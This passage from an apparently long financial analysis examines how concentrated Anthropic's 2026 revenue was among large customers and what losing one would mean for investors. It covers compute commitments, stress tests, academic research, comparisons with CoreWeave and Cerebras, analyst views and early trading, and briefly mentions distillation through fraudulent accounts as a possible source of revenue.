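Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude's output to train competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5, the model on which Composer 2.5 is built. If the accusation is correct, Claude may have helped to train one of its own replacements, though the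 announcement doesn't establish that Kimi K2.5 was trained on Claude's output.

Those 16 million exchanges can't explain much of the 5% to 7%. Even at a dollar each, they would have brought in $16 million, about 1% of the lower estimate. So either there was much more distillation later in the year, or most of the money came from other violations, such as use from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude.

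In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90% to 99%. Distillers' payments may not have fallen by as much. Distillers who get little for their money will probably stop paying eventually, and any resulting loss of revenue would fall mostly in the fourth quarter of 2026 or later.

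## How the concentration changed in 2026

In 2025, Anthropic's two largest customers each supplied 12% of its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%, and the five largest together supplied about 25%. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports all of these figures from the public S-1, so the 12% shares no longer depend on secondhand accounts of the leaked draft. Fried also reports the 25% figure.

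The decline may not continue. McEachran quotes Anthropic as expecting to still get "a significant portion of our revenue from a limited number of customers" and warning that some customers' shares may rise.

Cloud platforms still handled 48% of sales over the nine months. No customer exceeded 10%, so the public filing evidently counts the platforms' users as customers, not the platforms themselves, as the draft did.

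### From 29% to 21%

Rijo gives revenue of $4.731 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion for the second. Third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion brought the nine-month total to $33.2 billion. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that this was 13 times the revenue for the same months in 2025.

According to Sacra, customers outside the top five supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21% for the top five. Together with the 25% for the nine months, that is enough to work out the first half:

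first-half share = (25% × 33.242 − 21% × 16.956) ÷ 16.286 ≈ 29%

The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Top-five share | From the top five | From everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to June | 16.29 | 29% (derived) | 4.75 | 11.54 |
| July to September | 16.96 | 21% | 3.56 | 13.40 |
| Nine months | 33.24 | 25% | 8.31 | 24.93 |

The 21% is less certain than the 25% because only Sacra reports it. Sacra also says usage-based sales made up 79% of nine-month revenue, which leaves 21% for everything else. It may have mixed up the two 21% figures, though two unrelated shares can easily round to the same number.

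Rounding matters less, because the share fell across the whole range of possible values. If the 25% was between 24.5% and 25.5%, and the 21% between 20.5% and 21.5%, the first-half share was between 27.6% and 30.7%.

The five largest customers in the third quarter may not be the five largest over the whole nine months. If the two lists differ, the nine-month five supplied less than 21% of third-quarter revenue and therefore more than 29% of first-half revenue. The first half's own five largest customers supplied at least that much, so concentration would have fallen further than if the lists were the same.

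It is unclear how the five largest customers' share moved between the first and second quarters. If it was 29% in both, they paid about $3.4 billion in the second quarter and $3.6 billion in the third, a rise of 6%. Because the figures are rounded, the change could be anywhere from a 2% fall to a 14% rise. Everyone else's spending rose by about 64%, so nearly all of Anthropic's growth over the summer came from outside the top five.

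Discounts for big buyers can't explain a gap that large. Even if the five largest customers had received the whole $600 million of price cuts and discounts that Anthropic estimated for the quarter, adding it back would raise their growth only to about 23%.

### A smaller share of a larger sum

The five largest customers paid an average of about $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026, three times what each of the two largest paid in all of 2025. They averaged $712 million each in the third quarter. The largest of the five paid between about $1.7 billion, the nine-month average, and $3.3 billion, which is 10% of revenue.

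A customer's share falls whenever its spending grows more slowly than Anthropic's revenue. Each of the two largest customers of 2025 paid an average of $46 million a month that year. The table shows the share of revenue that one of them would have had in the first nine months of 2026 at different levels of spending.

| Monthly spending compared with 2025 | Paid in nine months | Share of revenue |
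| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | $206 million | 0.6% |
| The same | $413 million | 1.2% |
| Four times | $1.65 billion | 5.0% |
| Eight times | $3.3 billion | 9.9% |

The absence of a 10% customer in 2026 is therefore no evidence that either of the two customers left or cut back. Either could have increased its monthly spending eightfold and stayed below the threshold. A customer that kept its spending constant would have dropped to 1.2% of revenue. Outsiders could not easily distinguish it from one that halved its spending, because both would be below 10%.

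Losing an average top-five customer in 2026 would have cost Anthropic 5% of its revenue, compared with 12% for losing either of the two customers in 2025. But Anthropic would have had to replace about $2.2 billion a year instead of $550 million.

### Comparing two customers with five

Anthropic's revenue became less concentrated in 2026. Two customers made up 24% of revenue in 2025, while the top five made up 25% in the first nine months of 2026. The figures cover different numbers of customers because the 10% rule applies only to customers above that threshold. Anthropic had two such customers in 2025 and none in the 2026 period, for which it gave a top-five share.

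The disclosures limit what the missing figures could be. In 2026, the top five customers supplied 25% of revenue, so the two largest must have supplied at least 10% of revenue together, and at most 10% each. In 2025, the third, fourth and fifth largest customers must each have supplied less than 10%.

| | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two largest customers | 24% | 10% to 20% |
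| Five largest customers | 24% to 54% | 25% |

The two largest customers' share of revenue fell by at least four percentage points. The top-five share almost certainly fell too. It could have been as low as 25% in 2025 only if the third, fourth and fifth largest customers each paid about $15 million, compared with $550 million for the two largest.

The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all customers' percentage shares, also appears to have fallen. For 2025 it was between 288 and about 865. For 2026, five customers at 5% each contribute 5 × 5² = 125, and the index would be close to that minimum if all other customers were tiny. It would be highest, at roughly 370, if the other large accounts were also close to 5% each. Customers worth at least $100,000 a year supplied 74% of revenue, which leaves room for about 15 accounts with 5% each, including those five.

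Anthropic's revenue was as concentrated as if it had come from 12 to 35 equal-sized customers in 2025 and from 27 to 80 in 2026. The ranges overlap slightly, so the index alone doesn't prove that concentration fell, but concentration could have risen only if the distribution of customers was unusual in both years.

### Large accounts and small ones

According to Rijo, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to 30 September 2026. Of these, more than 1,900 brought in over $1 million, and about 250 brought in over $10 million.

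Customer accounts of at least $100,000 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of the twelve months' revenue, according to Sacra, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The percentage is consistent with the financial accounts, in which revenue for the last quarter of 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 adds up to $35.3 billion.

Because the five largest customers paid $8.3 billion in 2026 alone, it is possible to split the large accounts further.

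| Customers | Number | Revenue over twelve months | Share | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five largest | 5 | At least $8.3 billion | 24% | $1.7 billion |
| Others worth at least $100,000 | About 11,900 | At most $17.8 billion | 50% | $1.5 million |
| Everyone else | About 40 million | $9.2 billion | 26% | $230 |

About half of Anthropic's revenue therefore came from thousands of businesses that paid an average of around $1.5 million each. That is much better evidence of a broad customer base than anything available for 2025. Some of those businesses were still very large customers, and Anthropic's sixth-largest customer could have been almost as big as its fifth.

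The number of accounts above $100,000 rose from 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. Existing customers cross that threshold as they spend more, so the increase doesn't measure how many new customers Anthropic gained. For example, a business that paid $12,000 one year and $108,000 the next would join the count.

### Net revenue retention

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier paid, on average, about nine times as much as they had then. The measure leaves out customers who joined since. For example, if a hypothetical company had three customers in September 2025 and gained a fourth the next spring, its net revenue retention for September 2026 would count only the first three.

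| Customer | Paid in September 2025 | Paid in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| B | $30,000 | Nothing |
| C | $10,000 | $860,000 |
| A, B and C together | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| D (new) | Nothing | $400,000 |

Retention is $900,000 ÷ $100,000 = 900%, even though the largest customer cut its spending by a third and the second-largest left. Customer C accounts for all the growth. Retention can be high at any degree of concentration, because the calculation adds up dollars regardless of how many customers they come from.

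Fast growth also inflates the measure. A business usually starts with a trial of Claude and, if it likes the results, moves real work over in the following months. At a fast-growing company, a large share of last year's customers were new and still paying trial-sized bills. A mature software company has few such customers, so it can't reach a figure like Anthropic's, however satisfied its customers are.

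The choice of period can add to the effect. Suppose a customer joined in July 2025 and has paid $1,000 a month ever since. If a company compares the twelve months to the end of September 2026 with the twelve months before, this customer's total rises from $3,000 to $12,000, which is 400% retention with no increase in use.

The 900% figure suggests that most of Anthropic's revenue came from customers it already had in September 2025. If the figure covers all customers and compares third quarters, those customers paid about 9 × $1.382 billion = $12.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is 73% of revenue, which leaves $4.5 billion from newer customers. If it compares twelve-month totals instead, the older customers' share is 65% to 75%.

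The retention figure will almost certainly drop. For it to reach 900% again in a year, the customers of September 2026 would have to pay more than $150 billion in a single quarter. Even if retention fell to 200% in 2027, customers would still be doubling their spending.

### What the large accounts have in common

In *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) writes that customer concentration "is not a major issue". That is reasonable if the worry is one company leaving, but less reassuring if many customers have the same reason to cut back.

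The customer counts don't show which industries the large accounts are in. About 250 of them are Fortune 500 companies, which do business in almost every industry, but these companies are only 2% of the total.

Pricing data suggest that many of the biggest accounts pay for programming, whatever their industry. A business spends less than $75 a month on Claude for each employee who doesn't code, so it would need more than 11,000 such employees to spend $10 million a year. Heavy users of Claude Code can cost up to $1,500 a month each, so about 560 of them could reach the same total. Companies that build Claude into their own products can also spend a lot, and some of those products don't involve code.

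Large accounts also depend on the same few models. According to Azhar, more than 80% of revenue came from models no more than six months old. Customers evidently move to new versions quickly, which helps Anthropic when a release goes well. But if a release disappoints, or Anthropic has to withdraw a model as it did in June, it affects most customers at once.

Cost is another shared concern. Axios warned in June that Anthropic's strength with businesses could become its "Achilles heel" if those customers rebelled against AI spending. Michael Levine, the chief financial officer of Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because a rival could leap ahead. Finance chiefs who think this way will avoid long commitments to any AI company, including Anthropic.

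Losing an average top-five customer would remove 5% of revenue. A 7% spending cut across all accounts worth at least $100,000 would have the same effect, and a 20% cut would remove about 15% of revenue.

A standard formula shows how much protection a larger number of customers gives. Suppose that each customer's spending typically ends up a certain percentage, σ, above or below what Anthropic expected. Let H be the Herfindahl index divided by 10,000, and let ρ be the correlation between customers, which is 0 if they change their spending independently and 1 if they all move together. The typical surprise in total revenue is then:

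σ × √(H + (1 − H) × ρ)

The table uses σ = 50% and the lowest possible index for each year. The correlations are illustrative, since nobody outside Anthropic has the data to measure them.

| Correlation between customers | Typical surprise, 2025 | Typical surprise, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 17.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.3 | 28.3% | 27.8% |

If customers act independently, the lower concentration in 2026 cuts the uncertainty by about a third. But at a correlation of 0.3 it makes almost no difference, because the risk then comes from what the customers have in common.

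By the estimates above, the five largest customers barely increased their spending in the third quarter of 2026, while the rest raised theirs by more than half. If Mowshowitz is right that a period of weaker model quality held back growth that quarter, a mild shock shared by all customers slowed their spending unevenly.

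## What losing a large customer would mean for investors

A customer that stops using Claude also stops paying for it, often at short notice. But Anthropic has committed to paying for computers years ahead, and it owes much of that money whether or not it uses the machines. The cost of losing a large customer therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic can find another use for the computing capacity that customer used.

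### Computing that Anthropic must pay for

According to the draft prospectus, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. Dina relays Reuters' finding that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of this spending, roughly $414 billion, or had to pay it regardless of usage. A promise to pay a minimum sum whether or not the buyer uses the capacity is called a take-or-pay commitment. The draft says of the Google contract, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." If the minimum for a year were $10 billion and Anthropic used $7 billion of computing, it would still have to pay the other $3 billion.

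The total rose with each later filing.

| Document | Total commitments | What the total covers | Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft prospectus | $518 billion | Six partners | |
| S-1, 26 October | Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud computing, plus chip leases | |
| Amendment, 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases | $69.8 billion |
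| Amendment, 10 November | $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases | $70.7 billion |

The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The stated commitments exclude a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

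The table's totals for the draft and the first amendment don't cover the same things, so the $377 billion increase is not all new deals. The three big cloud contracts can be compared directly. The draft listed $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amendment's figures as $121.3 billion, $110.0 billion and $44.9 billion. Those contracts grew by about $24 billion in total, so most of the increase came from chip leases, other suppliers and a wider count.

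Some of the computing is easier to give up. Anthropic can end its $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Ending it would save $3.75 billion a quarter, about five times what an average top-five customer paid in the third quarter of 2026. It would also remove capacity that serves other customers, so it only makes sense if demand falls by much more than one customer's usage. SpaceX can also end the agreement, and PitchBook estimated in June that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

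Sean adds that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity, so if a data centre opens late, Anthropic also pays later.

### Cash and revenue set against the bill

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity on 30 September 2026, about twice the $69.8 billion due over the following 12 months. Sacra breaks the total down into $95.6 billion of cash, $36.3 billion of short-term investments and $14.8 billion that Anthropic could still borrow. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments.

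Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to business partners, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together with its September liquidity, this makes about $264 billion, ignoring whatever the company has earned or spent since. That is enough to pay next year's computing bills even if Anthropic lost any one customer.

The later bills are harder to pay. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the first year. The remaining $381 billion falls in the following three and a quarter years, an average of $117 billion a year.

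At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion in revenue a year. It has to pay slightly more than this for computing over the next year, and far more after that. In the third quarter, it earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. To keep that ratio with $117 billion of computing, it would need about $200 billion in revenue a year.

An average top-five customer pays about $2.8 billion a year at the third quarter's pace, which is 1.4% of $200 billion. The commitments depend on Anthropic roughly tripling its revenue, and no existing customer is large enough to determine whether that happens. Kahn quotes Anthropic's S-1, in which the company says it must "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash it has promised.

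In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how he decides how much computing to reserve. A company loses customers to rivals if it reserves too little, but may be unable to pay if it reserves too much. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning a level of demand it thinks it has about a 90% chance of exceeding. That margin should absorb the loss of one customer fairly easily. But Amodei said this before Anthropic signed the SpaceX deal, and outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the percentile.

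### Two stress tests

Suppose that one large customer leaves on the first day of a period, and that everyone else keeps buying the same amount at the same price. If R is the revenue that customer would have paid and s is the share of it that Anthropic recovers by saving costs or reselling capacity, then:

new operating loss = reported operating loss + R × (1 − s)

In 2025, a 12% customer paid about $550 million. With nothing recovered, losing it would have widened the operating loss from $8.06 billion to $8.61 billion, or by 7%. At the end of that year, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would have covered about two and a half years of operating losses at the reported rate. Without the customer, they would have run out roughly two months sooner. (An operating loss isn't the same as cash spent, so this is only approximate.)

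In the third quarter of 2026, the top five customers paid an average of $712 million each. Losing one customer of that size would have more than doubled the operating loss, from $567 million to $1,279 million.

The second result is a much larger percentage, even though the customer made up only 4% of revenue instead of 12%, because the reported loss was small. According to Rijo, that loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme in which Anthropic matches donations. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion, and losing the customer would have halved it.

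Recovering some of the money softens both results. The table gives operating losses in billions of dollars.

| What Anthropic recovers | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8.61 | 1.28 |
| The average cost of serving the customer | 8.13 | 1.17 |
| Half the revenue, by selling the capacity to other Claude users | 8.34 | 0.92 |
| All the revenue, by the same means | 8.06 | 0.57 |

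The serving costs used in the table's second row fell relative to revenue between the two periods. Kahn reports that they were $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 135% higher than a year earlier. That implies about $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025, or 88 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 15 cents in the first half of 2026. The table applies each first-half rate to the whole period.

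When Anthropic spent 88 cents on serving each dollar of revenue, a large customer contributed only 12 cents per dollar towards training models or paying staff. Losing that customer would have cost Anthropic about $66 million, if it could have avoided the cost of serving it. When serving costs 15 cents, each lost dollar of revenue takes away 85 cents that would have paid for other expenses. Large customers had become a smaller share of revenue by 2026, but each dollar from them mattered about seven times as much to the operating result.

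These are averages, and Anthropic earns a lower margin on a large buyer with a big discount. PitchBook guessed in June, before the serving costs were public, that high-volume API customers might yield a margin of only 15% to 25%. At a 20% margin, and if Anthropic could avoid the costs that make up the other 80% of revenue, losing the top-five customer would widen the quarterly loss by about $140 million. If that customer bought through a cloud platform, Anthropic would also stop paying the platform fee on its purchases, which would reduce the damage a little further.

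Renting out the idle computers would recover little of the lost revenue, because a tenant would pay only for the computers. At the average serving cost, the computers behind $712 million of Claude revenue cost Anthropic about $107 million. The bottom two rows of the table apply only if Anthropic sells the freed capacity as Claude, to customers it otherwise couldn't have served.

If Anthropic had lost a large customer in the third quarter of 2026, it probably could have sold the freed computing capacity to others, since it was so short of capacity that it rented $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing. Even without new buyers, it could have used the freed machines to replace some of the rented ones. The loss would therefore probably have cost less than the full $712 million.

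The same reasoning fails in a general downturn. If many customers cut back together, nobody would be waiting for the capacity, and other AI companies would have machines to rent out too. SpaceX already sells capacity it doesn't need for its own models, according to its filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Rents for AI chips would fall just when Anthropic wanted to sublet. Resale therefore protects investors well against the loss of one customer but poorly against a fall in demand for AI.

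Both tests cover a single period, but shareholders have a claim on all later profits. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. If investors kept to that multiple, losing $2.8 billion in annual revenue would reduce the company's value by about $63 billion, or $3.50 a share. They might also lower the multiple if they thought other customers would leave too.

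### What research on customer concentration has found

Academic studies disagree about whether a few large customers are good for a supplier, partly because they measure different things.

*Customer-Base Concentration* (Patatoukas, 2012) used about three decades of disclosures by listed US companies, which must report any customer that provides at least 10% of their revenue. It measured each supplier's customer concentration with a Herfindahl index of its major customers' shares of its revenue. Suppliers with more concentrated customers earned higher returns on their assets. Large customers pushed prices down, but suppliers spent less on sales and administration to serve them and used their assets more efficiently. When a company's concentration rose, its operating expenses per dollar of sales tended to fall afterwards.

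Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan (2016), in *Customer-Base Concentration, Profitability, and the Relationship Life Cycle*, found that the benefit of customer concentration depends on how long the companies have worked together. Concentration was associated with lower profits in the early years, because the supplier was spending heavily to serve its new customer, and with higher profits as the relationship matured. Hui, Liang and Yeung (2019) reported that suppliers with major customers were less profitable, and attributed this to the customers' bargaining power.

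Investors and lenders seem to care more about the danger of losing a large customer than about the savings from serving one. *Customer Concentration Risk and the Cost of Equity Capital* (Dhaliwal, Judd, Serfling and Shaikh, 2016) found that shareholders demanded higher returns from suppliers that relied on a few large customers, especially suppliers that were more likely to lose one. *Customer Concentration and Loan Contract Terms* (Campello and Gao, 2017) found that banks charged such companies higher interest, lent to them for shorter periods and imposed more restrictions.

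These results are compatible. A supplier can earn more in a typical year because it has one big customer that is cheap to serve, and still be a riskier investment because losing that customer would hurt it badly. The studies of profit describe typical years, while the studies of financing costs describe what people charge to bear that risk. Suppliers that go under after losing a big customer also stop filing accounts and drop out of the data, which makes concentration look more profitable than it is.

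A small change in the return that shareholders demand can matter more than the lost sales. The simplest valuation formula divides next year's free cash flow, F, by the gap between the required return, r, and long-term growth, g:

value = F ÷ (r − g)

PitchBook's valuation of Anthropic uses a required return of 12% and long-term growth of 3%. If worry about large customers raised the required return to 12.5%, the value would fall by about 5%, even if nobody left. (The half point is an illustration, not a finding from the research.)

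Several things limit how far the research applies to Anthropic. Much of the efficiency in the older studies comes from holding less inventory, and Anthropic has none. Its customer relationships are very young, so the findings on the early years of a relationship are the most relevant. Its revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so a customer's share of annual revenue is out of date before anyone can publish it. A study that relied on the 10% rule would record no concentration for the 2026 period, although the top five customers supplied a quarter of revenue.

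The research on loans may still be useful, because Anthropic's suppliers borrow to build the computing capacity it uses. If lenders charge those suppliers more interest because they worry about Anthropic's customers, the suppliers could pass the extra interest on to Anthropic through higher computing prices.

### How other AI companies compared when they listed

Anthropic's dependence on two customers was mild by the standards of AI companies that have tried to go public.

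| Company | Period | Largest customers' share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave | 2024 | Microsoft 62%; top two 77% |
| Cerebras | First half of 2024 | G42 87% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Two customers at 12% each |
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | None above 10%; top five 25% |

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips in its data centres, disclosed before listing in March 2025 that nearly all its revenue came from contracts that committed customers to pay. Microsoft, its largest customer, therefore could not simply stop paying. Each of Anthropic's customers accounts for a small share of its revenue, but much of that revenue has no long-term commitment behind it. Anthropic's shareholders therefore have to worry about usage every month, whereas CoreWeave's had to worry about whether the company could deliver and what would happen when Microsoft's contracts ended.

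Investors paid $40 a share in CoreWeave's IPO, below the planned range of $47 to $55. Its debts and heavy spending would also explain a low price, so we can't tell how much of the discount was for its dependence on Microsoft.

The AI chipmaker Cerebras showed in its 2024 filing to go public that it depended almost entirely on G42, an Emirati technology group that was also an investor. It withdrew the filing in October 2025. A US national-security review of G42's investment had held up the listing. An outside event affecting one customer can disrupt a supplier's plans even while that customer keeps buying.

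CoreWeave's later history suggests that contracts with big customers don't remove the risk. In mid-October 2026 its bonds yielded about 16%, and insuring $100 of its debt cost nearly $12 a year, according to Reuters figures in 凤凰网's *同一机构两份相反报告* (2026). An analyst at the investment bank Stifel said the debate about the company had shifted from demand to where the money would come from.

### Cloud companies with several roles

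Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic, rent it computers, resell Claude and offer their own models. The stakes in the table are Bloomberg's figures, cited by Dina (2026) in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*.

| Company | Share of Anthropic | Anthropic's commitment to buy its computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Nearly 15% | $110.0 billion |
| Google | About 14% | $121.3 billion |
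| Microsoft | Size not given; bought more in November 2026 | $44.9 billion |

Most of the obligations between Anthropic and Microsoft fall on Anthropic. Microsoft could tell its engineers to stop using Claude next month, and Anthropic would still owe Microsoft whatever minimum its computing contract sets. If Microsoft was one of Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025, Anthropic could quickly lose a major customer and still have to buy computing from it.

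PitchBook argued in June that Amazon and Google were both Anthropic's largest sources of revenue and its largest shareholders, so a retreat by either would hurt Anthropic's revenue and its shareholder base. It guessed that the two supplied 15% to 30% of revenue. The S-1 has since shown that no customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026, so their own purchases supplied at most 20% together. The part of PitchBook's range above 20% fits only if it includes what Amazon and Google resold to others. The warning still holds, because a cloud company that fell out with Anthropic could cut its own purchases, promote Claude less to its clients and sell its shares.

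The shareholdings also give the cloud companies a reason not to do this. Amazon's stake was worth over $200 billion at the offering price, so damaging Anthropic to win some extra sales for its own models would cost Amazon a lot of money.

The partners also cannot easily steer Anthropic through shareholder votes. The buyers in the $26.0 billion private sale were Google, Microsoft and five chip companies: AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. They bought non-voting Class N shares, so their influence comes from contracts, prices and access to computers.

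The private sale equals 37% of what Anthropic has to pay for computing over the next year, and some of those payments will go back to the investors who bought in that sale. Critics of the AI industry often complain about such circular payments, which here make the investors' support a less independent sign of confidence than a purchase by a pension fund. But these investors paid the same $83 a share as the public, and they lose money if the shares fall.

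### How analysts read the risk

Most analysts recommend the shares, and their published arguments are about total demand, not any particular customer.

Scott Berg of the investment bank Needham, who set a price target of $150, calls Anthropic the "leader in frontier intelligence" and points to businesses rushing to adopt coding agents, according to Chittum's *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* (2026). Chittum also reports targets of $135 from Canaccord Genuity and $120 from Wedbush, and a Goldman Sachs forecast that revenue will rise from roughly $52 billion in 2026 to $136 billion in 2027. Goldman Sachs was one of the two banks leading Anthropic's share sale, so it had a reason to be optimistic. But Patrick Walravens of Citizens, a bank that Anthropic doesn't list among its underwriters, expects almost the same revenue, $52.5 billion and $137 billion. His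 target is $125, according to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026). Walravens lists competition from Google, OpenAI and cheap open-weight models among the main risks.

In *Chasing New Frontiers*, Malik Ahmed Khan (2026) of the research firm Morningstar expects Anthropic to gain market share because businesses will pay extra for the best model. He gives the company a "narrow" economic moat, meaning a real but limited protection against competitors, based mainly on research skill and lower costs. He describes customers' switching costs as only "emerging". On that view, large customers stay because Claude is good and could leave if it stopped being the best.

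The most bearish named analyst is Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye, who advised clients on 24 November to bet against the shares and set a target of $59. 凤凰网, relaying Bloomberg, reports his view that investors are becoming less willing to finance data centres, that a shortage of computing would limit Anthropic's sales, and that competition could keep pushing token prices down. He expects revenue of about $120 billion in 2027, compared with analysts' average forecast of $136 billion.

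That $16 billion gap is larger than the roughly $14 billion the five largest customers would pay in a year at the third quarter's pace. The shortfall in Wang's pessimistic forecast is therefore larger than the revenue Anthropic would have lost if all five had left then, although revenue still more than doubles in that forecast.

Wang's colleague Andrew Freedman publicly distanced himself from the report. Freedman sees a 15% to 20% chance that Anthropic becomes for office workers what Microsoft's operating system was for computer users. He also expects computing to get cheaper, which would let Anthropic cut prices and keep its margins. Still, he rated the shares a hold and suggested that short-term investors wait, because early shareholders would soon be free to sell.

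Ken Mahoney, who runs Mahoney Asset Management, also advises against buying. He told Chittum that too much about Anthropic remains unknown, and cited a *Financial Times* column on its infrastructure commitments. By the column's estimate, they would bring an adequate return only if Anthropic's revenue passed $600 billion a year. That is about nine times the third quarter's annualised revenue. The estimate depends on what counts as an adequate return and how long the equipment lasts, but investors are right to worry about the commitments, because keeping the largest customers won't be enough if Anthropic has promised too much.

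### The share sale and the first weeks of trading

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the estimated range of $70 to $78, and sold about 980 million of them instead of the 825 million it had planned two days earlier. The offering raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total reached $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares.

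So investors wanted the shares even though the filing had disclosed the large customers and the weak contracts. But some had expected a higher price. Morningstar's interview with Harrison Rolfes mentions reports that Anthropic would aim for a valuation of $2 trillion, a third more than it got.

| Date | Price | What else was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed just over $97 | US share indexes fell to seven-month lows |
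| 24 November | Closed at $81.92 | Other AI shares fell |
| 30 November | First close above $100 | Amodei proposed a framework for AI regulation |
| 1 December | About $110 | The investment bank Baird recommended the shares |
| Reported on 3 December | Closed at $119.68 after a record $123.18 | News about AI and cryptography |

The first close is from Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), and the last row is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The shares had traded as low as $73.85 before recovering, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026).

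None of this shows how much investors worry about large customers. To measure the effect of one piece of news, financial economists usually compare a share's return on the day of the news with the return they would have expected from the market's movement that day:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

They estimate a and b from the share's earlier trading, but Anthropic's shares had none. Reuters reported on the two customers seven weeks before the listing, and the public filing disclosed the 2026 customer figures more than three weeks before it. The first price on Nasdaq already reflected investors' response to this news, so there is no price from before the news to compare it with.

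Later share price movements don't help, because Anthropic published no new customer figures to explain them. From 24 November to the close reported on 3 December, the shares rose by 46%, adding nearly $700 billion to the company's value. The $63 billion that losing one customer might cost would be hard to detect in a change that large. On 24 November alone, the shares fell by nearly 7%, or more than $100 billion. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, reports that CoreWeave and Nebius, which both rent out AI computing, were down 8% that morning. Investors were evidently worried about more than Anthropic's customers.

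Anthropic's own news can also affect the price in opposing ways. Before the price first closed above $100, Amodei wrote in an essay that the company had delayed training its next model until January. Ygal Arounian of Wedbush noted that a longer delay could reduce revenue, but investors were also waiting for a cybersecurity announcement and considering reports that OpenAI was struggling to raise money. The price rose, and nobody can say how much each piece of news contributed.

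A better test would come if Anthropic announced, once its shares had a trading history and on a day with no other major news, that a named large customer had left. Investors could then compare the fall in the share price with the lost revenue, though the fall would also reflect their worry that other customers might leave too.
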